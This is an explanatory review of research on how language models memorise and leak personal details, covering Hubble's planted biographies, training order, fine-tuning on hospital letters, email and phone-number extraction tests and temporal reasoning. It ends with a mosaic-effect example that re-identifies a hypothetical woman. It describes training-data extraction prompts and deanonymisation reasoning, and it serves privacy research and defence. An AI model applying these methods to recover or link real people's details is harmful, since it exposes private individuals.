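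Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that models' recall of personal details rose sharply, rather than steadily, once those details passed a threshold share of the training text. They mixed invented biographies, each with a birth date and four other facts, into web text and varied the biographies' share. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30 per cent of the text or less, but its accuracy jumped to 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after about 3,000 passes through the biographies of 320,000 people.

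Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its total penalty most by storing patterns that occur throughout web text. Storing a person's birth date becomes worthwhile only if the date appears often enough or the model has capacity to spare. Consistent with this, the models memorised more when the researchers kept only a random subset of the biographies and repeated each one more often. The threshold was also lower for larger models. This fits Hubble, where 16 appearances in 100 billion tokens were enough for a model more than 100 times the size of the one that failed after 3,000.

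Dilution is of limited use to Oskarby. It protects her if the number of pages about her stays the same while the corpus grows. But a developer who collects five times as much of the web will probably also collect more copies of the Courier's report, and will add text about people who were missing from the smaller corpus.

### Early and late in training

Wei and colleagues trained six more models of 1 billion parameters, with the insertions confined to one half or one quarter of training. A model given all the copies in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one given them all in the last quarter memorised more than a model given them throughout. In tests on saved versions of these models, recall of other kinds of text inserted 256 times rose while the copies kept coming, peaked when they stopped, and then faded. The team therefore recommends, second, putting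 sensitive text early in training.

"Early" here means early in the order in which the training software processes text, not early in history. The software that trained Hubble shuffled its documents. In a shuffled corpus, the Courier's 2009 report may come near the end of training and a story from last week near the start, so a conviction is not safer because it is old. If a developer saves a source such as an archive of court reports for the end of training, the people named in it face a higher risk, whether their cases date from 1994 or 2024.

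The effect of order also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each of their four-digit canary codes in the first, middle or last fifth of a fine-tuning run on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They used either a constant learning rate or one that declined along a cosine curve, a common choice. The highest possible exposure was 13.3 bits.

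| Position of the eight copies | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, declining rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

With a constant learning rate, codes planted late in training leaked most, as in Hubble. When the rate declined, they hardly leaked, presumably because the last training steps changed the parameters so little. The same reversal occurred in four models that process images as well as text. Hubble's learning rate also followed a cosine curve, but it never fell below a tenth of its peak, which may be why late details still leaked most there. In one of the image-and-text models, two copies 125 steps apart left a stronger trace than two copies 16 steps apart.

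Putting sensitive text early is therefore a good idea only for some training schedules. It also requires a developer to know which texts are sensitive, which is difficult when even a friend's blog post can reveal someone's hospital stay. And later training can bring back some details that have faded from a model's answers.

### Names and dates that appear only in the input

When an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own documents, each training example has an input, such as a patient's letter, and a target, the answer the model should learn to give. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal details leak when they appear only in the inputs.

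The team's main data were real records, so they planted nothing in this part of the study. They took 26,306 discharge letters that an orthopaedic department in Munich had written between 1996 and 2014, and trained models to write each patient's follow-up plan. They masked personal details in the targets. They had also located the details in the letters, so they could check what each model produced before and after fine-tuning. To test extraction, they prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a detail. A second version of the test added the detail's first character.

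Fine-tuning had little effect on how well the main model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, completed names. It completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When given the first letter, it made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning. Afterwards, four of the five training runs gave between 29 and 36, and the other gave 91. The number of different names was 15 before fine-tuning and averaged 14 afterwards, so the fine-tuned models mostly repeated a few names more often.

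The fine-tuned model completed 1,342 dates correctly, but the same model had completed 1,339 before it was given any access to the letters. Discharge letters tend to mention the same few days repeatedly, so the model probably inferred most of these answers from the cue. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model might have mistakenly reported more than a thousand memorised dates. For postcodes, fine-tuning reduced the number of correct answers from 775 to 30. Across all types of detail, the share that the model completed fell from 0.93 to 0.60 per cent.

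Szep and colleagues also used a looser count, which accepts any name that appears anywhere in the letters. Fine-tuning raised this count from 945 to 4,803 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it from 1,234 to 499 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. These totals are hard to interpret because common surnames can match by accident. When the team told the 1-billion-parameter model that it was performing a "data recovery task", its total rose to 46,186, and they concluded that the plain test underestimates memorisation. That conclusion is doubtful, because the version without fine-tuning scored 45,637 with the same instruction. The instruction seems to have made the model produce more names, whether or not it had memorised them.

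Their finding on repetition appears to contradict Hubble. How often a name occurred in the letters explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it. But some of the most frequent details were in the letters' headers, which don't help in planning a patient's care, and the model memorised them only at a learning rate ten times higher. Frequency in the letters was therefore related to usefulness, whereas Hubble assigned repetitions at random to keep them independent of other factors.

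Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has another weakness, since training on hospital letters also teaches the model what hospital letters look like. *TRAP* (2026) uses a better control in its fine-tuning tests on student essays and medical diagnoses. It splits the documents in half and trains one model on each half in the same way. Each model's results on the half it wasn't trained on indicate how well the other model could have done without seeing the details.

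### Codes that the model can copy

Schwarzschild and colleagues varied how much of a secret the input reveals when the target always contains it, whereas in the Munich study the model never had to produce the names. In their simplest task, the input is a rough email with the sender's name and address, and the target is a polished version that ends with a four-digit code. During training, the input shows the code, shows it in encoded form, or has "[redacted]" in its place. The researchers then test the model on inputs that hide the code.

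The models barely memorized codes that were visible in the input during training. GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned to sort bank customers' queries, had a median exposure below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances of each code, close to the level for a code it had never seen. When the code was redacted from the input, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances. The gap was wider for a 7-billion-parameter image model that read codes from screenshots. Its exposure was 1.4 bits after 128 appearances with the code visible, but reached the maximum of 14.3 bits after four appearances with the code hidden.

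The models had learned to copy the code from the input. When the researchers replaced the visible code with a new one, the bank model gave the new code every time and the image model did so in 91 per cent of cases. This makes sense given the penalty that drives training. A model that can copy the code already gives it a high probability, so storing it would lower the penalty very little. If the code is missing from the input, the model can lower the penalty only by linking the code to the name beside it.

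Encoded codes fell in between. When the researchers shifted a code's characters four places along the alphabet, its median exposure after four appearances was 3.1 bits. Also reversing its eight characters raised this to 8.8 bits. In general, the harder it was to work out the secret from the input, the more of it the model memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that can already do the decoding might memorise less, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model that can subtract an age from a date would store fewer birth years from texts that give both.

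For a clinic, the risk of memorisation depends on the training task. If it fine-tunes a model to summarise letters, with Oskarby's letter in the input each time, the model can copy "2014" from the letter. If the clinic instead trains the model to answer "When was Maren Oskarby admitted?" without the letter, the model has to store the date in its parameters, and a handful of repetitions may be enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure in the first case as a guarantee, because other questions might recover what theirs did not.

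### How planted people differ from real ones

Dora Sloan exists in a single text, which gives all her details together and is repeated in full. Oskarby's details are spread over a choir page, a court report and a deleted blog post. Some of these may misspell her name or leave it out, and other people may share it. An experiment with planted biographies can't show whether a model would connect such fragments or confuse her with someone of the same name. The court applicants in Hubble are real, but the researchers measured only what the models had learned from the inserted sentences.

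A model may also memorize a planted detail more strongly when other planted text is repeated often. In the image model, adding often-repeated canaries raised the median exposure of codes that appeared once from 4.1 to 7.0 bits. Wei and colleagues found very little interference between their different kinds of insertion, but each of their runs with biographies mixed people who appeared once with people who appeared up to 256 times, all in the same template. Their models even gave higher probabilities to biographies that were absent from their training text. Hubble may therefore overstate the risk to someone whose details appear once, in wording that no other page shares.

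The difference in size between Hubble and commercial models is a harder problem. Hubble's largest model has 8 billion parameters, while the largest open model has about 350 times as many. Hubble's larger corpus is a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. Models with more parameters can memorise a detail from fewer repetitions, but more text dilutes each detail, so the two differences have opposite effects. Hubble varied both, but over too narrow a range to show which effect would be stronger at the scale of a commercial model. Gu and colleagues also warn that when a small model learns almost nothing from a set of facts, its results may not indicate what a larger model would learn from the same text.

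## Tests on models whose training text is open to inspection

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only queries, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. Carlini's group later showed that larger models memorise more.

Some developers publish a model together with its training text, so researchers can count leaks of personal details. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on the Pile, an open collection of 383 billion tokens that includes research papers, patents, subtitles and web pages. The personal details in the Pile are real, unlike those in planted biographies, but researchers can't control how often each one occurs or how easy it is to guess.

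### Contact details checked by hand

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) built detectors for email addresses, North American telephone numbers and IP addresses. Each detector searches for a pattern of characters and then discards lookalikes. The telephone detector, for example, rejects a ten-digit number if its area code doesn't exist, if it is a placeholder such as 123-456-7890, or if a word like "isbn" or "patent" comes just before it. Even so, most of the telephone numbers it found were false alarms. The team estimates that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 307,000 telephone numbers.

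They checked a sample by hand and kept the 483 details that were real. They then gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and used greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of details that each model reproduced exactly.

| Parameters | Email addresses (214) | IP addresses (127) | Telephone numbers (142) | All (483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
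| 410 million | 8.4 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 billion | 12.6 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.8 |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 13.6 |

The growth with model size comes almost entirely from email and IP addresses. Telephone numbers show no clear trend, since the largest model got only six right and the 410-million-parameter model got five. Subramani and colleagues' own results hardly support their further conclusion that memorisation grows with the amount of training. The average share of characters the largest model got right stayed about the same from the middle of training to the end.

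Partial answers were more common than complete ones. When a telephone number had no country code, the largest model gave the correct area code about 20 per cent of the time and the whole number about 3 per cent of the time. Subramani and colleagues count a correct area code as a privacy risk because it suggests where someone lives. However, a model can often guess the area code from a page that mentions Dallas without having memorised the number. It may also guess a complete email address, since the text before an address often contains its owner's name. The study doesn't test how often Pythia correctly guesses addresses that were not in its training text.

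### How much of the answer is in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tackle this problem directly. Suppose that Oskarby's email address is maren.oskarby@gmail.com and a tester types "name: Maren Oskarby, email:". A model that has no information about her could still produce the right address, because many people combine their first and last names in this way. Luo and colleagues therefore treat a correct answer as evidence of memorisation only if the prompt gives little of it away. Their test works as follows:

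1. Collect passages that contain a name, an email address and a telephone number from mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. The team gathered about 48,750 of these in 32 languages.
2. Prompt a model trained on mC4 with either the 100 tokens before the detail or a short template containing the person's name.
3. Record a hit if the exact address or number appears in the model's next 15 tokens.
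4. Calculate a cue score, which measures how much of the detail the prompt already contains.
5. Recalculate the hit rate using only the details whose cue score is below a chosen threshold.

The cue score ignores punctuation, spaces and capital letters:

cue score = length of the longest run of characters shared with the prompt ÷ length of the detail

For an email address, the calculation scores the parts before and after the "@" separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by length. The example prompt contains all 12 letters of "marenoskarby" and, because it includes the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The cue score is therefore (12 + 4) ÷ 17, or 0.94. If Oskarby's address were alto1978@ellerwickchoir.org, each part would share only one character with the prompt, and the score would be 2 ÷ 22, or 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, only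 the second address could count as evidence of memorisation.

The largest model tested, a version of mGPT with 13 billion parameters, reproduced few details even before the team applied a threshold. Given the original 100 tokens, it produced 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 telephone numbers (0.23 per cent). The average cue score was 0.90 for correct email addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Below a threshold of 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses was close to zero. Many of the correct telephone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

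The model gave the right email address in 0.06 per cent of cases with the name templates, and more than four-fifths of these were Gmail addresses. It gave only a few correct telephone numbers, all of them in Russian. In each case, the template also included the person's email address, which contained the digits of the number.

The strongest evidence comes from a comparison with 16,826 examples that were not in the training text. At every cue threshold, the model got about the same share of these right as of the examples it was trained on. Training on an address therefore seems to have made very little difference to whether the model could produce it.

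A high cue score doesn't prove that the model guessed, though. The model could have memorised Oskarby's Gmail address from a web page, and the threshold would still exclude it. The comparison with unseen addresses suggests that such cases are rare, but doesn't show which ones they are. There are also a few low-scoring exceptions. According to the main text, correct telephone numbers occurred only at high cue scores, but the appendix lists an English number with a score of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. It also lists a Belarusian email address with a score of zero.

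Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses or telephone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real addresses and 2,074 real numbers. The team considers this leakage negligible because the success rates were below 0.3 per cent and many results were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". The telephone numbers are harder to dismiss because the prompt contained no more than a country code. But some invented numbers will match real ones by chance, and the test doesn't show how many.

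### Why the leakage rates differ

Pythia reproduced 19.6 per cent of email addresses and mGPT only 1.08 per cent. Neither figure excludes answers with high cue scores, so cue control doesn't explain most of the gap between the two studies, and the choice of documents probably matters more. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, on addresses from the Enron emails in that collection, and it got 0.95 per cent right. The largest Pythia model that Subramani and colleagues tested is about the same size and was also trained on the Pile, but they took their addresses from all parts of it.

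*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026), another study of Pythia, supports this explanation. Maricato selected 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number. For each one, Maricato gave the model the text just before the detail and sampled 32 continuations, then repeated the test with text from an unrelated document. Maricato counted a leak only if the exact detail appeared in the first test and not in the second. The version with 6.9 billion parameters leaked details from 83 documents, or 16.6 per cent. The rate was 35.8 per cent where the preceding text was computer code or similar material, and 12.1 per cent where it was ordinary prose.

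Code is the most heavily duplicated material in the Pile, according to Maricato. A programmer's address in a software licence may appear in thousands of projects, while most people's addresses appear on a few pages at most. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) checked extracted details against the Enron emails to separate real ones from inventions. They found that extraction increases with repetition and model size, as in the Hubble experiment.

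Maricato's comparison rules out addresses that the model produces in any context, but not guesses based on a name. A model given a page that names Maren Oskarby might guess "maren.oskarby@gmail.com", which it would be unlikely to produce from an unrelated document. Some of the 83 leaks could therefore be guesses of the kind that Luo and colleagues describe. IP addresses are better evidence of memorisation because they can't be guessed from a name, and Pythia reproduced 14.2 per cent of them. But a technical log may print the same address several times, in which case the model could copy it from the prompt.

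Decoys are another way to detect guessing. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) tested three models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, on email addresses from the Enron collection and on addresses the models had never seen. The models never produced an unseen address, but they recalled more of the real ones after further training on unrelated facts. Guessing is unlikely to explain this if the decoys were as easy to guess as the real addresses. The largest of these models is about 50 times the size of the largest that Luo and colleagues tested, so results for mGPT may understate what bigger models memorise.

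*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports that GPT-J correctly completed 16 per cent of email addresses on average, while Luo and colleagues found 0.95 per cent for the same model. The reason for the difference is unclear. Both tests used prompts taken from the training text, but they may have used different documents or lengths of prompt. To find out how much of Pythia's leakage is guessing, researchers could calculate cue scores for the 483 details that Subramani and colleagues checked. They could also test the model on similar addresses from outside the Pile.

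### Memorised text that other models can complete

Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that earlier researchers had classified as memorised by a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They gave the opening of each string to OLMo, a model of the same size trained on a different collection of text. OLMo completed 52 per cent of the strings with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and it matched or outperformed Pythia on 39 per cent. They conclude that most of the strings are predictable and contain no sensitive personal details, and that the usual tests therefore exaggerate the privacy risk.

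Many of their examples are clearly predictable, such as a list of consecutive dates in July 2014. But 52 per cent is only just a majority, and a string isn't necessarily predictable just because OLMo can complete it. The two models were trained on different collections, but these can contain the same popular texts. For instance, both models completed a passage from the Bible. They also completed a long code that websites use to check a common piece of software. No general pattern would allow a model to work out that code, so OLMo had presumably memorised it too. The conclusion about personal details is based on an inspection of sample strings. One of these is a copyright notice with a software developer's name and email address, which are personal details even though the developer meant to publish them.

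These results are compatible with those of Subramani and colleagues, because the two teams calculated different proportions. Ghosh and colleagues found that few of the memorised strings they examined contained personal details, whereas Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia could reproduce about one in seven of the personal details they examined. A model can memorise many contact details even if they are a tiny part of everything it memorises.

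### The original wording and a stranger's question

Most of the high leakage rates come from prompts copied out of the training text. A stranger who can copy the words before Oskarby's telephone number from a web page can usually read the number there too. Leakage matters more when the page has disappeared and someone has kept only part of it.

Longer extracts from the training text make leakage more likely. In *Private Memorization Editing*, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo produced 96 correct email addresses when given 50 tokens of the original text and almost twice as many when given 200. Prompts that relied on an association with a person recovered at most 68 addresses across all the models tested. mGPT also leaked more when given the original text, with 1.08 per cent of addresses correct, compared with 0.06 per cent when given a template containing the person's name.

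In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still reveal memorized personal details when the text preceding those details is translated or paraphrased. They took 200-token extracts from English web pages in the Pile, each followed by an email address, telephone number or Twitter handle. They translated the extracts into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and paraphrased them in all five languages. Models could still produce many of the details after a close translation, and those with better multilingual skills recovered a larger share. The team searched online for a sample of the translations and found none, so the models were unlikely to have learned from them. Paraphrasing sharply reduced the share of details recovered, even in English.

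Guessing from names doesn't fully explain this. A paraphrase keeps the general meaning of a passage, so if names alone had produced the answers, paraphrasing should have had less effect. The result suggests that the models had linked the details to a particular passage, not just to a person. But the paraphrases also changed the order in which people and organisations appeared, which may have moved a helpful name further from the end of the prompt.

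An employer who asks a chatbot about Oskarby might type her name and perhaps her town, but would not type the original passage or a close translation of it. The name templates used by Luo and colleagues are the closest match to this kind of question, and they produced very few correct answers. However, the models tested are small by current standards and were not fine-tuned to answer questions.

### Differences between languages

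Given the original text, mGPT reproduced 67 Swedish and 65 Finnish email addresses but only 21 English ones, from about 2,000 examples in each language. It reproduced no Chinese, Tamil or Ukrainian addresses. Luo and colleagues attribute much of this variation to differences in script. Email addresses normally use Latin letters, so a name written in Latin script reveals more of the address than the same name in Chinese characters. With a cue threshold of 0.5, the rate was close to zero in every language. French accounted for half of the correct telephone numbers, because many of the French pages contained several nearly identical numbers.

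In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) argue that a language's structure affects how much training text a model leaks. They fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical sentences in English, French, Italian or Spanish, then prompted them with the openings of those sentences. With five-word prompts, they extracted fewer than 1,000 different pieces of text in English, about 1,200 in French, more than 6,000 in Spanish and more than 8,000 in Italian. They attribute Italian's result to its more repetitive word patterns and describe French and Spanish as more resilient.

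The Spanish figure doesn't fit that description. Different developers built each language's starting model from different text, so the differences may have nothing to do with grammar. The extracted pieces were general medical sentences, not details about identifiable patients. These results are a reason to test privacy protections in more than one language, but they are weak evidence that Italian speakers face a greater risk than French speakers.

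### From contact details to life events

All the tests described here on real personal details use contact details or similar identifiers, which are convenient because software can find them by their format and check an answer character by character. A birth date has some of the same advantages. Like a telephone number, it usually has no connection with its owner's name, so a model can't guess it as easily as a Gmail address. The low rates for telephone numbers are therefore a better guide to what might happen to the date on Oskarby's choir page than the rates for email addresses.

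The comparison is still rough. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to store, while a birth date within a given century takes about 15, so a model needs less space for the date and is more likely to produce it by chance. The prompt may also provide a different kind of cue. A person's age helps in working out their birth year, but a cue score based on shared characters would miss this.

A model could state Oskarby's fine and hospital stay in its own words, which makes them even less like a telephone number. It could also guess correctly that she had once been ill. To test for recall of such events, researchers would need to judge each answer by its meaning and compare it with answers about similar people whose records were not in the training text.

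## Whether a better grasp of time exposes more about people

Events such as a fine, a hospital stay or a change of address have dates, so a model that is good with dates might reveal more about people's lives than one that isn't. *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) raises this possibility in an appendix on the harm the research could do, warning that as models get better at handling time, they "might inadvertently reveal sensitive personal details or historical events" that people would rather keep private. The paper gives no evidence for this one-sentence warning, which appears next to similar ones about fake news with invented timelines and unequal access to the technology.

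The benchmark in the same paper can't test the warning, because the team designed it to keep models from relying on memory. In 2,800 of its questions, a model gets a list of facts with codes in place of names and must find, for example, which entity was the "R17" of "E69" in 1932. Another 1,850 questions involve calendar arithmetic. Without the codes, models fall back on what they remember. Given the names and dates of Chelsea's football coaches, Gemini Advanced correctly named the one before Mauricio Pochettino, but it got the same question wrong when codes replaced the names. Only one of the seven kinds of fact list comes from real data, the public database Wikidata, and names are replaced with codes there too. A perfect score would show that a model can reason about time, but not what it remembers about real people or whether it would reveal it.

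No later study appears to have tested the warning directly. The evidence that does exist concerns three abilities, which could expose different things:

| Ability | What the user already has | What the model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Dating an event | A description of the event | When it happened |
| Choosing the fact valid at a given time | A name and a year | The person's address, employer or partner in that year |
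| Ordering supplied facts | Several texts about a person, perhaps without a name | A timeline, and possibly the name |

### Dating an event

The most detailed test of dating uses news headlines. Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected more than 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024, each with its exact date. Their method, TimeShift, puts a date in front of a headline, as in "It is 16 September, 2023", and computes the probability that the model gives to the whole text. It then narrows the date down:

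1. Try every year and take the one that gives the highest probability. If it is wrong, stop.
2. Try every month of that year in the same way. If the best month is wrong, stop.
3. Try every day of that month.

The team preferred this to asking the model for the date because its free answers vary between runs and range in precision from "early 2023" to a particular day.

The best of the models was Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters. It got the year right for 55.16 per cent of events, the month right for 42.09 per cent of the events that passed the first step, and the day right for 8.97 per cent of those that passed the second:

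exact-date accuracy = 0.5516 × 0.4209 × 0.0897 ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 per cent

A random guess among the 2,557 days in those seven years would be right 0.04 per cent of the time, so the model did about 50 times better than chance. Most of this advantage came from getting the year and month right. Once it had both, the model picked the right day less than three times as often as random guessing would.

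Fine-tuned versions usually did worse than the pretrained models they came from. Gemma's accuracy fell to 44.11 per cent for years and 1.23 per cent for exact dates. Herel and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes models more flexible but worse at recalling details. But in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models generally beat pretrained ones on a different test, although both kinds received the questions as plain text. The test used 2,003 well-known facts that held for more than three years, including the marriages and relationships of celebrities, and checked whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability after a correct date than after an incorrect one. The choice of facts may explain the disagreement, since a ten-year marriage is mentioned far more often in the training text than an event that made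 headlines for one day.

Both studies found that the models' knowledge of dates was fragile. When Herel and colleagues reworded headlines that Gemma had placed in the right year, the model placed only 39 per cent of them correctly again. In the study of lasting facts, the five best models preferred the correct date in 72 to 83 per cent of comparisons. But the most consistent model preferred every correct date to every incorrect one for only 6 per cent of the facts.

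These models are old, and newer ones appear to have no published TimeShift scores. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial chatbots. The nearest recent result comes from a multiple-choice test in *Put the World Back* (2026), built on GDELT, a database of world news. Without timestamps, Anthropic's Sonnet-5 got 43 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, probably because it remembered the events. With timestamps, another recent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, matched a remembered story to one of the listed dates in 46 per cent of its runs. Current models evidently recall when news events happened and use this without being told to, but the test doesn't show how often they know the exact day.

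These figures are for world news that many outlets reported. Oskarby's fine appeared in one local paper, so they probably overstate how well the same models could date it. TimeShift also gives the model the headline, and an employer who could type out "magistrates fine Maren Oskarby for drink-driving" would already know the most damaging part. The date would add less, such as how old the offence is or which issue of the Courier to look for, though the employer could also combine it with other details.

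*LLMLagBench* (2025) locates the end of a model's training data from a drop in its knowledge of the news. It includes a question about the exact date of an actor's death. Few people would object to that, but a similar test about private events would be hard to run ethically, because publishing questions about ordinary people's illnesses and convictions would itself expose them.

### Choosing the fact that was true at the time

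People change address, employer and partner, so a question about any of these has several correct answers unless it includes a year. How a model recalls a fact that doesn't change helps explain how it uses the year to select one answer.

A model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and in each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. Two kinds of component update these numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks transform the numbers at each token separately. Mor Geva and colleagues worked out in 2023 how these parts complete a prompt such as "The capital of France is":

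1. The model enriches the numbers at "France" with things it has learned about the country.
2. The words "capital of" send information about what the prompt is asking for to the last token.
3. At the last token, attention heads extract the matching item, "Paris".

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) extended this account to facts that change over time. For example, the correct way to complete "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year: adding "In 2010" at the start makes the answer Real Madrid, while "In 2020" makes it Juventus. The researchers call such a year a temporal anchor. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using Wikidata facts for the years 2010 to 2020. They kept only cases in which a model recalled at least two different correct answers for different years.

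They then blocked attention from chosen tokens to the year and measured how much this hurt the model's ability to give the right answer. The year affected the answer through two routes.

One way the year affects the model's answer is through the person's name. In the early and middle layers, the activations at the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" change with the year and come to favour the club he played for at that time. To test this, the researchers copied the activations at the name from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another. The answer for the first year became more probable and the answer for the second less so, while the probabilities of the person's other answers hardly changed. The effect was mostly specific to the person. A general signal for the year, which the researchers estimated from other names, reproduced at most about a quarter of it.

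The other route bypasses the name. Information about the year passes directly to the last token from the middle layers onward, and feed-forward blocks in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer. Transferring only this signal from one prompt to the other closed 37 to 49 per cent of the gap between the two years' answers. With the feed-forward blocks held fixed, the same transfer closed no more than 1 per cent.

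The effects of the two routes are roughly additive. In about three-quarters or more of the cases where either route helped, both did. Together they accounted for 69 to 90 per cent of the year's influence. Questions about offices people had held relied more on the name route, while questions about sports teams relied more on the direct route.

A newer fact doesn't necessarily overwrite an older one in a model, which matters for privacy. A model can hold several employers for one person and choose between them based on the year in the question. Someone who asks where Oskarby lived in 2012 might therefore get an address that she left long ago. But because the researchers selected facts that the models already knew for more than one year, their results don't show how often a model retains such a history, least of all for a private person. Improving how a model chooses between dated facts makes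 its answer more likely to belong to the year in question, and so more useful to whoever is asking, but doesn't add any facts to the model.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) identified a few attention heads that seem to specialise in this task. They called these temporal heads and tested them by setting their output to zero. The table gives the average percentage score on facts that depend on the year and on facts that don't.

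| Model | Year-dependent facts, heads on | Heads off | Unchanging facts, heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 29.7 | 25.6 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7 billion) | 22.4 | 19.8 | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 35.4 | 26.0 | 59.8 | 60.6 |

The loss is modest and almost entirely limited to facts that depend on time. The same heads also respond to indirect descriptions, such as "in the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so a user may not need to know the year.

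Niwa and colleagues found a weaker effect. When they removed what the most time-sensitive heads read from the person's name, the model's top answer changed in only 2 to 5 per cent of prompts. The two results are compatible, because Park and colleagues turned off whole heads, including anything they read from the year itself. Still, the evidence doesn't suggest that a single component controls how a model handles time.

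### Putting facts in order

In *Test of Time*, sorting facts into a timeline was the hardest of the eight tasks with coded names. Claude 3 Sonnet got 24 per cent of these questions right, GPT-4 got 28 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 36 per cent. These averages understate how well the models of 2024 handled short lists. In a larger version of the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 89 per cent of timelines right for the lists from Wikidata, which averaged 25 facts, but only 15 per cent for the densest kind of list, which averaged 620 facts in the smaller version. The public traces of someone like Oskarby are much closer to 25 facts than to 620.

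Exact durations were harder. The three models got only 13.5 to 16 per cent of these questions right, partly because they miscounted leap years. However, about a fifth of GPT-4's wrong answers were within one day of the truth, and an error that small would hardly protect anyone's privacy.

Assistants that remember earlier conversations already build timelines of their users' lives. *CALM* (2026), a design for such an assistant, has the model consult a table of dated events before it answers a question about order or duration. *SAGE* (2026), which describes another memory system, analyzes 22 mistakes on such questions, including one about how many days a user took to find a house after starting work with an estate agent. The system most often failed by leaving out some of the dated evidence, which happened in 12 cases. It got the duration wrong in seven and confused the order or a word such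 as "first" in only three.

A timeline can be damaging even if every entry in it is harmless. Intelligence agencies have long known this. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) recounts a 1951 exercise that reproduced most of a classified order of battle, a list of military units and their positions, from public sources alone. This is usually called the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) applies it to AI research assistants that have access to a company's confidential documents. Each web search may reveal little, but someone who can see all the searches may be able to piece together what the documents contain.

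Dates are particularly useful for identifying people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together could identify 87 per cent of the US population. It also cites a study of mobile phone records in which four points, each a place and a time, identified 95 per cent of people.

An example with simpler numbers shows why. Suppose the friend's blog post had left out Oskarby's name. It mentions that the patient turned 36 that spring, that a court had fined her for drink-driving five years earlier, and that this was her eighth season in a choir. A reader who knows that the post dates from 2014 can work out that she was born in spring 1978, got the fine in 2009 and joined the choir in 2006. Assume that each of these dated facts is true of 1 person in 100, and that the facts are independent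 of each other. In a region of a million people, the expected number who fit all three is

1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1

Now assume that each fact, without its date, is true of 1 person in 10. Then 1,000 people would fit all the facts. In this example, a model that can turn "five years earlier" into "2009" narrows the candidates from 1,000 people to roughly one.

An expected number of one doesn't guarantee a unique match. If the patient is among the million, on average about one other person fits, and the chance that nobody else does is only 37 per cent. A fourth fact of the same kind would raise that chance to 99 per cent. Real facts are also rarely independent. If people who fit the first two facts have a 1 in 10 chance of fitting the third, there will be about ten other matches. Mistakes with dates also protect the patient. A reader who gets each year right 55 per cent of the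 time, like Gemma in the TimeShift test, would get all three right only 17 per cent of the time. The reader still needs records that give these facts alongside names, which the choir's website and the Courier's archive supply in Oskarby's case.

### Harm without a disclosure

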